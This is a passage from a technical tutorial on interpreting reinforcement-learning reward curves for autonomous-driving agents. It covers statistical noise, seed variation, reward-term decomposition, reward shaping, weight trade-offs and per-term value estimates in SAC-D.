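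Developers can also cause a dip by changing the reward weights. If a policy in the invented task crashes halfway on 20 per cent of its drives, raising the collision penalty from 20 to 40 immediately lowers its average return from 36.5 to 32.5. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues, 2026) changes several weights during training. The collision penalty grows from 1.0 to 2.69, the progress reward fades to zero, and the reward for reaching the goal at the wrong speed falls from 3.3 to 0.33. To see whether the driving changed, a developer can score the same drives under the old and new weights and plot both lines.

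In self-play, the other vehicles also change during training. Suppose all vehicles learn to pull into smaller gaps. Each one saves time when it merges but loses time when others cut in front of it, so the average return can fall even though each would do better than before in the old traffic. Testing every new checkpoint among vehicles that run a fixed, older one isolates this effect. If the return in these tests keeps rising while the self-play return dips, the changed traffic is the likely cause of the dip.

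Several of these causes can coincide. In Qiu and colleagues' training, the weights shift, the scenes become denser and the other vehicles keep learning. They report that standard PPO can overshoot during such transitions, and that a variant with tighter limits on each update had fewer late collapses. They do not show learning curves, so readers cannot see how deep or long the collapses were. Their evidence is the final success rate on recorded highway scenes, 96.3 per cent with the variant and 91.9 per cent with standard PPO.

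### Noise within one run

Some dips and rises have no cause beyond chance. In the invented task, take a policy that crashes halfway on 20 per cent of its drives and completes the rest cleanly. Its average return is 36.5, but every single drive returns either 45 or 2.5. The standard deviation of the returns is

42.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 17.

An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 17/√100 = 1.7, which is the typical distance between that average and the true one. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.7 × √2 = 2.4. Two averages therefore have to differ by about 1.96 × 2.4 = 4.7 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

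A difference of 4.7 points in reward corresponds to a change of 11 percentage points in the crash rate. A worthwhile improvement, such as from 20 to 15 per cent, would therefore usually be indistinguishable from noise. With 4,096 episodes per point on the curve, the detection threshold falls to about 0.7 reward points, or less than two percentage points in the crash rate.

The threshold applies to two points that the developer chose in advance. A curve with 201 points has 200 steps between neighbours, and about ten of those will exceed 4.7 by chance even if the policy never changes. A reader who picks out the largest drop and then looks for a reason will often find one even when the drop is only noise. Smoothing makes this mistake harder to notice because it turns random jumps into gradual rises and falls that look like trends.

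### Variation between seeds

More episodes give a more precise estimate of how well one policy drives, but not of how well the training method works. A second run with a different seed starts from different network parameters and collects different experience, so it can end with a different policy. *Let's Play Again* (2019) separates the variability of a single trained agent from this variation between training runs.

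Suppose three runs of the invented task end with crash rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Their average returns are 40.75, 36.5 and 32.25, with a standard deviation of 4.25. More evaluation episodes per run would not reduce this spread, because the runs themselves differ. The standard error of the mean over the three runs is 4.25/√3, or about 2.5. With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the mean instead of the usual 1.96. It therefore runs from about 26 to 47, and its upper end is above the return of a clean drive.

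A shaded band around a curve could show the standard deviation, the standard error or the confidence interval, which here are 4.25, 2.5 and 10.6 points on each side. Without a caption, the reader can't tell how far the runs differed.

Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times on the running robot, changing only the seed, and divided the runs into two groups of five. The two average curves differed so much that a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016, as if they came from different algorithms. An average over five seeds can therefore mislead, though this single split, out of 126 possible, does not show how often that happens. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

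Recent driving papers are not clearly better. Uppuluri and colleagues report 1.5 laps for their curriculum agent and 1.25 for the agent with traffic from the start, but the difference is hard to interpret because they give neither the number of seeds nor an interval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote".

The ± that Qiu and colleagues print after each result is the standard deviation over 512 test scenes. With that many scenes, the gap between 96.3 and 91.9 per cent is far too large to come from the choice of scenes. It could still come from the training seed, because the ± does not measure variation between training runs.

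### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, propose better summaries for studies limited to a few runs. One is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs end with returns of 44, 43, 42, 41, 40, 39, 12 and −10. The two failed runs pull the ordinary mean down to 31.4, while the interquartile mean is 40.5.

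The interquartile mean describes a typical run well, but it does not show that two runs in eight failed. It is also unsuitable for averaging episodes. If a policy crashes on 20 per cent of its drives, all the crashes are in the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean discards, so the result is a perfect 45.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend bootstrap intervals. The computer randomly draws as many scores as there are runs, with repeats allowed, and calculates the summary. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results. The stratified version draws separately within each task, so every task keeps its share of the scores. A driving study could treat each town or traffic density as a task.

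With three seeds on one task, the bootstrap's 95 per cent interval is too narrow. The chance that a resample draws the lowest score three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7 per cent, which is more than the 2.5 per cent that the method cuts off at each end. The same is true of the highest score, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest, or from 32.25 to 40.75 in the earlier example. If each score is equally likely to fall above or below the true mean, such an interval contains the mean only 75 per cent of the time.

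Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that intervals were too narrow with three runs but good with about ten. However, they pooled 26 Atari games, so ten runs gave them 260 scores, while a driving study with one task would have only ten. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found bootstrap intervals trustworthy only with at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and task, which would take 20 to 50 times more computing power. That is impractical for driving agents that train for days, so most comparisons between curves will remain tentative unless the differences are large.

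### The best checkpoint and the best seed

Developers often keep the checkpoint with the highest estimated return. This is a sensible way to choose a policy, but the estimate tends to overstate the policy's true return. Suppose training has levelled off and 20 checkpoints all crash halfway on 20 per cent of their drives. Each has a true average return of 36.5, which the developer estimates from 100 episodes with a standard error of 1.7. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 39.7 on average, which corresponds to a crash rate of 12.5 per cent. The apparent improvement comes entirely from selecting the highest estimate. Estimating the chosen checkpoint's return again on fresh episodes removes the bias.

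Reporting the best score during training can change which algorithm appears to win. Agarwal and colleagues compared two programs for learning Atari games, DER and CURL. CURL's published score was higher, but its developers had used a procedure similar to reporting the best score. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER with the same procedure, it scored far above CURL's published result. MacGlashan and colleagues avoid the problem by using the last ten checkpoints of each run, whatever their scores.

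Choosing among seeds has the same effect. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that some published code includes a search for the best seed. In their main benchmark, Charraut and colleagues train each method with three seeds and report the policy with the highest overall score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For the three runs of the invented task with a standard deviation of 4.25, that is 3.6 points. A method whose runs vary widely therefore gains more from reporting the best seed than one whose runs score similarly.

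## Splitting the total into reward terms

A separate curve for each reward term can show whether a higher return came from more progress, fewer collisions or a smoother ride, which even a precise estimate of the total reward does not show. Some terms grow merely because drives get longer, so a developer has to choose suitable units to read these curves. The developer also has to know the weights, which determine how much of one thing the agent can give up for another and still increase its total reward.

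### How the terms add up

If a reward has *k* terms, the return of an episode is

*G* = *w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*S*ₖ,

where *S*₁ is the sum of the first term over all steps of the episode and *w*₁ is its weight. The same equation holds for averages over many episodes and for the difference between two checkpoints.

In the invented task, checkpoint A drives at 10 m/s, finishes 40 per cent of its drives and crashes halfway through the rest. Checkpoint B never crashes, but it drives so slowly that it has covered only 295 metres when time runs out.

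| Reward term | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | +35.0 | +29.5 |
| Collisions | −12.0 | 0 |
| Time | −3.5 | −10.0 |
| Harsh acceleration | 0 | 0 |
| Return | +19.5 | +19.5 |

If checkpoint A came before checkpoint B in training, the total would stay flat even though the agent drove very differently, because the collision term would improve by 12 points while progress and time together lost 12. We can also calculate average speed from the terms. Checkpoint A covers 350 metres in 350 steps, or 10 m/s, and checkpoint B covers 295 metres in 1,000 steps, or 2.95 m/s.

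Different patterns of crashes can still produce the same per-term averages. If half of checkpoint A's crashes happened at 50 metres and half at 450 metres, all four terms would have the same values as before. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to plot where the crashes happen.

The logged terms should add up to the logged total, and checking this takes one line of code. If checkpoint A's terms add up to 31.5 but its total is 19.5, the log is missing the 12-point collision penalty. This can happen when the simulator removes a crashed vehicle before the logging code records its last step. A gap also appears if the software clips the total but not the terms, or averages the total and the terms over different episodes. Smoothing does not cause a gap as long as every curve has the same smoothing setting and starting point. Medians and interquartile means of the terms need not add up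 to the median or interquartile mean of the total.

Some rewards have no unique split. In *CaRL* (2025), the reward for a step is the percentage of the route completed in that step, multiplied by several penalty factors, minus a penalty for certain violations that end the episode. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) likewise multiplies progress by factors for lane position, speed, comfort and other qualities. Suppose a step earns 1 point for progress, and poor speed and poor comfort each halve it. The reward is 0.25, so the two factors reduce it by 0.75. Correcting the speed first would add 0.25, and then correcting the comfort would add 0.5. In the opposite order, comfort would account for 0.25 and speed for 0.5. Developers can avoid this arbitrary choice of order by plotting progress before multiplication and the average of each factor.

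The reward in *CaRL* also shows that a violation can be missing from every penalty curve. Six events end an episode, but only collisions and running a red light incur the final penalty. The other four (leaving the road, ignoring a stop sign, straying from the route and standing still for too long) end the episode without that penalty. If vehicles start leaving the road more often, the direct effect is that they earn less reward for progress.

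### Per episode, per step, per kilometre or per event

Only totals per episode add up to the return, but they depend on both driving style and the length of the drive. Suppose a vehicle in the invented task accelerates harshly on 10 per cent of its steps. It has 25 harsh steps and a comfort penalty of 0.5 if it crashes halfway, and 50 harsh steps and a penalty of 1.0 if it finishes the route. The penalty doubles when the vehicle stops crashing, although the driving is equally smooth and the penalty per step is 0.002 in both cases.

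The best unit depends on the question:

- **Per episode** shows how much each term contributes to the return.
- **Per step** suits qualities that a vehicle has throughout a drive, such as smoothness or lane position.
- **Per kilometre** suits collisions and other rare events. A policy that always crashes at 100 metres and one that always crashes at 400 metres both have a collision term of −20 per episode, but the first has 10 collisions per kilometre and the second has 2.5.
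- **Per event** shows how severe each event is, if the penalty depends on severity.

Rates per step can mislead when speed changes. With steps of 0.1 s, a vehicle that has one collision per kilometre has one every 1,000 steps at 10 m/s and one every 2,000 steps at 5 m/s, so halving the speed halves the collision rate per step even though the rate per kilometre is the same. Comfort scores per step can also mislead, because a parked vehicle gets a perfect score.

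The per-event unit matters when the collision penalty grows with speed, as in the reward used by Sisask and colleagues. With a weight of 1, the penalty for a collision is 1.5 at 5 m/s and 3.0 at 20 m/s. If collisions fall from 0.2 to 0.1 per drive while the impact speed rises from 5 to 20 m/s, the collision term stays at −0.3 per drive, so the curve is flat even though crashes have become rarer and much more violent.

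Developers also have to decide which steps to count. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) reports the share of steps that break its comfort limits, leaving out steps after a vehicle has reached its goal or the simulator has removed it. Dividing by the full episode length would give a better comfort score to a vehicle that finished early, because the empty steps would count as comfortable. The paper also measures the vehicle's actual acceleration rather than the acceleration the policy commanded, since a vehicle can exceed the limits even when the commands are gentle.

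For rates per kilometre, the developer should divide total collisions by total kilometres rather than average the rates of individual drives. If one vehicle crashes after 10 metres and another drives 500 metres without a collision, their rates are 100 and 0 collisions per kilometre, which average 50. Together they had one collision in 0.51 kilometres, or about two per kilometre.

Constants cause a similar problem with episode length. Delavari and colleagues list bonuses that add a small reward for every step without a collision. The curve of such a bonus mostly tracks episode length, so it rises when vehicles learn to stay parked. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a constant of 1.20 to its comfort reward, so a positive comfort curve does not imply a comfortable ride. A developer would have to subtract the constant before comparing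 smoothness.

### Outcome terms and shaping terms

Outcome terms measure what people want from a drive, such as arriving, avoiding collisions and giving passengers a smooth ride, while shaping terms only guide how the agent drives. An improvement in an outcome term means the drive got better in at least that respect, but a shaping term can improve while every outcome gets worse.

For example, suppose the invented task has a shaping term that gives 0.02 points for each step near the lane centre. A clean drive at 10 m/s takes 500 steps and earns 10 points from this term, while one at 5 m/s takes 1,000 steps and earns 20. The returns without shaping are 45 for the faster drive and 40 for the slower one. Shaping raises them to 55 and 60, so the agent now gets a higher return by driving slowly. A developer who plots only the total would see the curve rise as the vehicles slow down.

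Knox and colleagues looked for such mixtures in the 19 driving papers they surveyed. They judged that 13 included shaping in the reward and that another two arguably did. The shaping terms rewarded, among other things, passing other vehicles, keeping away from them, steering straight and not changing lanes. These hints can be wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a vehicle from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

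Eight of those 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight explicitly separated the shaping terms from the rest of the reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping. In one of the two, a racing-game study, Jaritz and colleagues reported that their cars did not take the best line through the track, partly because the reward kept them near the centre.

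Knox and colleagues acknowledge that classifying a term as outcome or shaping takes judgement, because driving has no agreed true reward to compare with. Even if some cases remain unsettled, they advise designers to define the outcome and shaping terms separately and report two returns, with and without shaping. In the example above, the return without shaping would fall from 45 to 40, revealing the problem.

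### Shaping terms that cancel out

One kind of shaping avoids changing which behaviour is best. The designer assigns each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher in more promising situations. At every step, the agent receives the change in potential. Without discounting, this is

*F* = Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation).

Over three steps, the shaping rewards add up to

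(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀.

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The sum for an episode of any length is therefore the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If two vehicles start and end in the same situations, one that weaves, brakes hard and drives on the wrong side of the road gets the same shaping total as one that drives perfectly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps on a loop can earn positive shaping reward. However, the agent cannot gain from driving in circles because other steps on the loop cancel that reward.

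With discounting, the shaping reward is γΦ(next) − Φ(current), where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding this reward leaves the best policies unchanged, and that no other shaping reward of this general type can guarantee this in every environment.

The guarantee can fail in tasks that end. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that shaping can change the best policy if episodes end in states with different potentials, and that setting the potential to zero at every ending prevents this. The discounted shaping total then depends only on the starting state. In a navigation task with deadly lava, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) finds that this total is the same for episodes that end in the lava and episodes that end at the goal.

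Such a curve can even mislead. In the invented task, the potential might be 0.1 per metre covered, set to zero when the vehicle arrives or crashes but not when time runs out. Clean drives and crashes would then both total zero, while a vehicle that creeps 295 metres before the time limit would total +29.5. The curve would therefore rise as more vehicles ran out of time.

Discounting can also make reward plots misleading, because they usually show undiscounted sums. Suppose the potential is −0.1 for each metre still to go and the discount factor is 0.99. A vehicle parked 500 m from its goal has a constant potential of −50, so the shaping term gives it 0.99 × (−50) + 50 = +0.5 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, the plotted total is +500, compared with about +175 for a clean drive at 10 m/s. The discounted totals, which matter for the guarantee, are both about 50. A developer who wants to know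 whether the shaping helped should look at the return without it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the choice of potential can still change how fast the agent learns. Such a change would show in how early the return without shaping rises.

The invented task's progress term has the same structure, with a potential of 0.1 per metre covered and no correction at the end, so its total depends only on how far along the route the vehicle got. Dividing that total by 0.1 should give the distance along the route between the first and last positions, which provides a simple check on the logging. The check fails for rewards that count backward movement as zero instead of negative, as in *Beyond Policy Support*, because a vehicle that reverses ten metres and drives forward again then earns progress for the same ten metres twice.

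### Weights as exchange rates

Dividing one weight by another gives the exchange rate between the two outcomes. In the invented task, a collision subtracts 20 points, which equals the reward for 200 metres of progress or the penalty for 200 seconds of driving time or 1,000 steps of harsh acceleration. One second of harsh acceleration subtracts 0.2 points, the same as two seconds of driving time. An agent therefore increases its total reward by braking or accelerating harshly for a second whenever this saves more than two seconds of driving time.

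These rates are easier to judge than the weights. Few people have an opinion on whether 0.02 is a good comfort weight, but most can say whether they would accept a second of hard braking to arrive two seconds earlier. Knox and colleagues calculated indifference points for crashes, in kilometres per collision, which serve the same purpose.

When a collision ends the episode, the agent loses the reward for the rest of the route as well as the collision penalty, so the total loss depends on where the crash happens. In the invented task, a crash reduces the total reward by 65 points at the start of a clean drive, 42.5 halfway and 20 just before the destination. The incentive to avoid a crash therefore shrinks as the agent approaches its destination, even though the collision weight stays the same.

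Changing one term's weight also changes how much every other term counts relative to it. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, trained one policy for fast driving and another for comfort on a simulated city street. Both rewards subtract 50 points for a collision. The fast policy earns up to 3 points per second for driving at the speed limit, and the comfort policy earns up to 1.5. Counting only these two terms, a collision cancels the reward from about 17 seconds of driving at the limit for the fast policy and about 33 seconds for the comfort policy.

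Overlapping terms change the rates too. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both cover damage to the vehicle in a crash, so the designer has to add them to find the full penalty for a crash.

The per-term curves then show which trade-offs the agent has made. Suppose two checkpoints both finish every drive, but the later one has a comfort penalty 0.6 larger and a time penalty 1.0 smaller, because its vehicles accelerate harshly for three more seconds per drive and arrive ten seconds earlier. The total reward rises by 0.4, so the reward favours this change. If the developers find the ride too rough, the comfort weight is too low. With 30 extra harsh steps per drive, the weight would have to exceed 1.0/30, or about 0.033 per harsh step, for this trade-off to lower the total reward.

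To judge such exchanges, it helps to separate outcomes from shaping reward, as Knox and colleagues do. An agent can make the drive better overall by giving up some of one outcome for more of another, if the weights are right, but the drive gets worse when the agent gives up an outcome for more shaping reward, even if the reward curve rises.

### Changing or removing a term

Exchange rates describe what the reward favours, but not how much a term affects the trained policy. A term's size is also a poor guide to its effect, since a penalty that is almost always zero can be the reason the vehicle brakes. The developer can test the effect more directly by retraining the agent with the term changed or removed. Because the runs have different rewards, the developer has to compare them on a common driving measure.

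*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) reports such a test with three groups of terms. Trained on safety terms alone, the model scored 98.6 out of 100 for avoiding collisions but made little progress. Adding the progress term raised its overall score to 82.4, and adding comfort raised it to 85.3. The first result is more informative because it shows that safety terms alone produced overly timid driving. The gains in the overall score are less surprising, since that score includes progress and comfort, which the new terms trained the model to improve.

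*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a planner, a program that generates many candidate paths and repeatedly picks the one with the best score. The score combines terms for collisions and distance to other vehicles, progress, and comfort. On a set of difficult scenes, changing the weights of these terms had only a minor effect on performance. Removing whole terms caused a noticeable drop, and removing progress caused the largest. Removing the collision terms reduced performance more in scenes that required lane changes in traffic than in the first set.

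A planner's choice can be insensitive to the weights because it changes only when a different candidate scores highest. For example, a comfortable path might have a progress value of 0.20 and an uncomfortable path 0.25. With the weights that Distelzweig and colleagues used, 0.9 for progress and 0.15 for comfort, the paths score 0.33 and 0.225. The comfortable path stays ahead until the progress weight passes 3, but if the comfort term is removed, the uncomfortable path scores higher.

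The result does not show that weights matter little in reinforcement learning. The planner chooses among paths that already keep to the road, the right direction and the speed limit, so bad weights can do only limited damage. A learning agent's choices are not restricted in this way, and small changes in its reward can lead it into different situations, from which it learns different habits. Distelzweig and colleagues also kept the weights in sensible proportions and never weighted comfort above progress.

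A sweep trains a separate policy for each of many weight combinations. *SPACeR* (2025) includes 22 driving policies with the same network design and different weights for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. Some settings reward the agent with 0.1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A deliberately wrong setting like this helps check the logging, because the collision curve should clearly change when crashing is rewarded.

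When several weights change at once, it is hard to tell which change caused a difference in driving. Braoui and colleagues gave their comfort policy half the fast policy's weights for speed and for keeping a typical following distance, and added a penalty for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The comfort policy kept an average gap of 6.4 seconds to the vehicle in front, compared with 3.0 seconds for the fast policy, and drove only slightly slower on average, at 4.40 m/s compared with 4.51. Any of the three changes could have widened the gap. Braoui and colleagues report an average jerk of 0.205 m/s³ for the comfort policy but no figure for the fast one, and their training plots show only the total reward. Neither policy collided in 25 test drives, but that is too few to compare their safety, because a policy that crashes on 11 per cent of its drives would still have about a 5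 per cent chance of completing 25 without a crash.

### One policy trained under many weights

Training a new policy for every set of reward weights takes a lot of compute. Sisask and colleagues avoid this by feeding random weights to their policy, so one network learns to drive under all of them. *TerraTransfer* (2026) also uses this method, which is called reward conditioning.

Random weights make the per-term curves harder to interpret. Suppose half the vehicles have a collision weight of 0.1 and crash on 20 per cent of their drives, while the other half have a weight of 0.9 and crash on 5 per cent. Dividing the average collision penalty of 0.0325 by the average weight of 0.5 suggests a crash rate of 6.5 per cent, but the true rate is 12.5 per cent, because the vehicles that crash more often have the lower weight. Developers using random weights therefore need to log the number of events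 as well as the weighted penalty.

Sisask and colleagues tested whether their policy responded to its weights by recording events in the last tenth of training. Vehicles with a low weight on hitting the road border hit it more often, but the effect levelled off above 0.25. At that weight, a vehicle that hits the border at 10 m/s loses 0.5 points, as much as it earns from two waypoints. Sisask and colleagues suggest that vehicles have little to gain from hitting the border, so a small penalty is enough to deter them. The rate does not drop further at 0.5 either, although a border collision ends the drive from that weight upward. In this case, a developer who kept raising the penalty would make the term's curve more negative without reducing how often vehicles hit the border.

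Collisions between vehicles followed a different pattern. In 49 per cent of them, one of the vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1. Since the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 19 per cent of random pairs include a vehicle with a weight that low. Pairs with both weights below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions. When one vehicle had a low weight, the other's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues explain that avoiding a collision takes cooperation, which limits what one careful driver can do. A careful vehicle's collision term therefore partly reflects how reckless its neighbours are.

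The comparison may exaggerate the effect of the collision weight. Only vehicles with a weight of at least 0.5 stop after a crash, so the others can crash again in the same episode. These repeat crashes could add to the share of collisions that involve the least careful vehicles, but they cannot explain differences among vehicles that are all below 0.5.

Vehicles responded most clearly to a setting that shifts their preferred position within the lane. They drove close to the offset they were given, except near the largest shifts to the right, where the road edge probably left too little room.

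Reward weights meant to make an agent more cautious do not always make it safer. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* compares three settings of one reward-conditioned policy in traffic controlled by simple rules. The aggressive setting has a collision weight of 0.2 and no comfort penalty. The normal and cautious settings both have a collision weight of 3.0, and the cautious one has twice the comfort weight. The policy collided most often and gave the least comfortable ride in the aggressive setting, as intended, but it collided slightly more often in the cautious setting than in the normal one.

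The paper attributes this to hesitation, which can cause dangerous situations in dense traffic. This is plausible, but the settings differ in other ways. The cautious vehicle also prefers to drive half a metre off the lane centre and must slow to below 5 m/s for its arrival to count, compared with 20 m/s in the normal setting. Either difference could contribute to the extra collisions, and testing this would require changing one at a time.

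*CounterPlay* (2026) describes a method suited to such tests. The simulator returns to a saved moment in a drive, restores every vehicle's state and memory, and replays the scene with different style weights for one vehicle. The policy, goal and deadline stay fixed. All versions share the same random draws, so a difference in outcome is less likely to come from luck in choosing actions. The other vehicles can still react, so the comparison includes the new style's effect on traffic. The method shows how an existing policy responds to its weights, but a policy trained from the start on a single set of weights might drive differently.

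### Reading the terms together

Most patterns in the per-term curves fit more than one kind of driving. The table lists common patterns, with terms measured per episode unless stated otherwise.

| Pattern in the curves | Behaviours that fit | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Progress rises and the collision penalty grows | Vehicles take more risks, or they survive the early part of the route and crash later | Collisions per kilometre and the position of each crash |
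| The collision penalty shrinks, progress falls and the time penalty grows | Vehicles creep or park, or they wait sensibly in denser traffic | The same checkpoints on a fixed set of scenes, with speed and stopping time |
| Progress and the comfort penalty both grow | The ride is rougher, or equally smooth drives last longer | Share of driven steps with harsh acceleration |
| Progress is steady and the time penalty shrinks | Vehicles drive faster, or they wait less at junctions | Speed while moving, number of stops and red lights crossed |
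| A shaping term rises and the outcome terms are flat | Vehicles follow the hint more closely, or episodes last longer | The shaping term per step and the return without shaping |
| The collision penalty is steady although collisions become rarer | Crashes happen at higher speed, or more of them involve vehicles with a high collision weight | Impact speed and weight for each collision |
| The collision penalty falls to zero and progress stays high | Vehicles avoid collisions, or the term misses some of them | The simulator's own contact records and replays of drives |
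| The total changes but no logged term does | A term is missing from the log, or the software rescales the total | The sum of the raw terms against the raw total |

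## Which reward terms drive the agent's decisions

A reward term with a high curve can have no effect on the driving, just as a penalty with a curve near zero can be the reason a vehicle brakes. If the designers of the invented task added 100 points to every episode regardless of what happened, the new term would have the highest curve on the plot but would not change any of the agent's decisions.

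The earlier example of a vehicle that can pull into a gap immediately or wait ten seconds for a safer one shows both effects. Suppose the first gap now has a 3 per cent risk of a crash and the second has none. The table gives the average reward from the decision to the end of the drive.

| Reward term | Wait | Go now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | +25.0 | +24.25 | +0.75 |
| Time | −3.5 | −2.425 | −1.075 |
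| Collisions | 0 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Total | +21.5 | +21.225 | +0.275 |

Waiting has the higher total, so an agent that maximises its return waits, and its collision curve stays at zero. Without the collision term, going now would score 0.325 points higher than waiting. Progress is by far the largest term, but only 0.75 points of it depend on whether the vehicle waits or goes.

Per-term curves can't show how each term's reward would differ between actions, because they record only the rewards that followed the actions the agent took. The developer also needs an estimate of what each term would yield after other possible actions.

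### One value estimate per term

SAC's critic already makes such an estimate for the total reward. It learns a Q-function, *Q*(*s*, *a*), the average discounted reward that the agent will collect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues split this function into component value functions, one for each reward term.

The split follows from the way the reward adds up. If the reward at step *t* is *w*₁*R*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*R*ₖ, then

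*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of Σₜ γᵗ(*w*₁*R*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*R*ₖ),

where γ is the discount factor. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, and the weights are constants, so they can move outside:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *w*₁*Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + … + *w*ₖ*Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*).

Each *Q*ᵢ is the average discounted sum of a single reward term. The "Wait" and "Go now" columns above show component values, weighted but not discounted.

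The equation holds only if all components refer to the same policy. Some methods with several critics drop this condition. *Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one group of critics for overall performance on a highway and another for safety. Each critic's value is defined by the actions that are best for its own reward. The collision estimate could therefore be based on a vehicle that waits at every gap and the progress estimate on one that never waits, and their sum would not describe any actual drive. Jin and colleagues use the critics to improve learning, where this matters less than it would in diagnosing a policy.

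### How SAC-D learns the estimates

MacGlashan and colleagues call their adaptation of SAC "SAC-D". One update works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws past steps from the buffer, which holds a separate reward for every term. SAC's bonus for randomness counts as one more term.
2. The critic has one output per term instead of a single output. The learning target for each output is that term's reward at this step plus the discounted estimate of the same term from the next step on. This estimate comes from a target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic that keeps the targets stable.
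3. SAC has two critics and therefore two target networks. SAC-D adds up the weighted outputs of each target network and takes all its estimates from the one with the lower total.
4. The algorithm moves both critics' outputs towards the targets.
5. It then updates the policy using the weighted sum of the outputs, just as SAC uses its single output.

The shared choice in step 3 avoids excessive pessimism. Suppose one target network estimates +24 for progress and −3 for collisions, a total of 21, while the other estimates +22 and −0.5, a total of 21.5. SAC-D uses +24 and −3 because they come from the network with the lower total. Taking the lower value for each term separately would give 22 − 3 = 19, which is below both totals.

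In step 4, a change that reduces the error in one term can increase it in another, because the outputs share most of the network. A variant of SAC-D therefore uses conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which adjusts the weight of each term in the update so that the term that would improve least improves as much as possible. CAGrad tended to give the least weight to the terms with the largest errors, which stopped one badly estimated term from dominating the update.

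MacGlashan and colleagues compared the algorithms on eight standard simulated tasks, in which the agent lands a spacecraft or makes a robot walk, hop or run. None involves driving on a road. All versions used settings previously published for SAC. SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly higher than SAC overall, but its scores varied more. A naive version, which took the minimum for each term separately and had no gradient correction, scored well below SAC.

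Without CAGrad, SAC-D roughly matched SAC on most tasks but did much worse on Ant, a four-legged robot. Ant rarely fails badly enough to end an episode, even before training, so the buffer contained few such endings. Each one cut off all future reward and produced a very large error in the critic. When the team removed these endings, SAC and SAC-D performed similarly. A driving agent that seldom crashes also has rare endings with large consequences, so a developer using SAC-D for driving should plot the critic's error for each reward term.

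The CAGrad correction slows updates considerably. On a two-legged robot crossing obstacles, SAC made 174 updates per second, SAC-D made 142 and SAC-D with CAGrad made 26. If updates limit the speed of training, a run that takes three days with SAC would take about 20 days with SAC-D and CAGrad, though a different solver might narrow the gap.

### The influence measure

Retraining without a term takes a full training run, so MacGlashan and colleagues estimate the term's effect with a cheaper measure, which they call influence. It compares how the next policy update would shift the action with and without the term:

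*I*ᵢ(*s*) = λ ‖∇*Q*(*s*, *a*) − ∇*Q*₋ᵢ(*s*, *a*)‖.

In this formula, *a* is the action the policy chooses, λ is the size of the update, and *Q*₋ᵢ is the total without term *i*. The gradient ∇ gives the slope of the estimate with respect to each part of the action, such as steering and acceleration, and the double bars denote the length of the resulting vector.

*Q* and *Q*₋ᵢ differ only by *w*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ, so a term's influence is λ times how steeply its own weighted estimate changes with the action. A term whose estimate is the same for every action has no influence, however large that estimate is. Dividing a term's influence by the sum of all terms' influences gives its fractional influence.

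For a small example, take a vehicle approaching a side road with a poor view. Its only action is its acceleration *a* in m/s², and the reward has two terms with these weighted estimates:

- progress: 25 + 0.4*a*
- collisions: −0.1(*a* + 3)²

If the policy chooses *a* = 0, the progress estimate is +25 with a slope of +0.4, and the collision estimate is −0.9 with a slope of −0.6. With λ = 0.1, their influences are 0.04 and 0.06, or 40 and 60 per cent of the total. The collision term has more influence although its estimate is about 28 times smaller. The slopes add up to −0.2, so the next update shifts the policy towards braking.

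The best action is *a* = −1, where the slopes are +0.4 and −0.4 and cancel, so each term has a fractional influence of 50 per cent. With two terms and one action, the split is even at every best action unless the vehicle is already braking or accelerating as hard as it can. With more terms, none can exceed 50 per cent at such a point. An even split therefore doesn't mean that the designers balanced the weights well.

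The measure also covers only small changes to the action. In the gap example, waiting and going are far apart, and the collision estimate could be nearly flat around each. The collision term would then have almost no measured influence, although removing it would reverse the decision.

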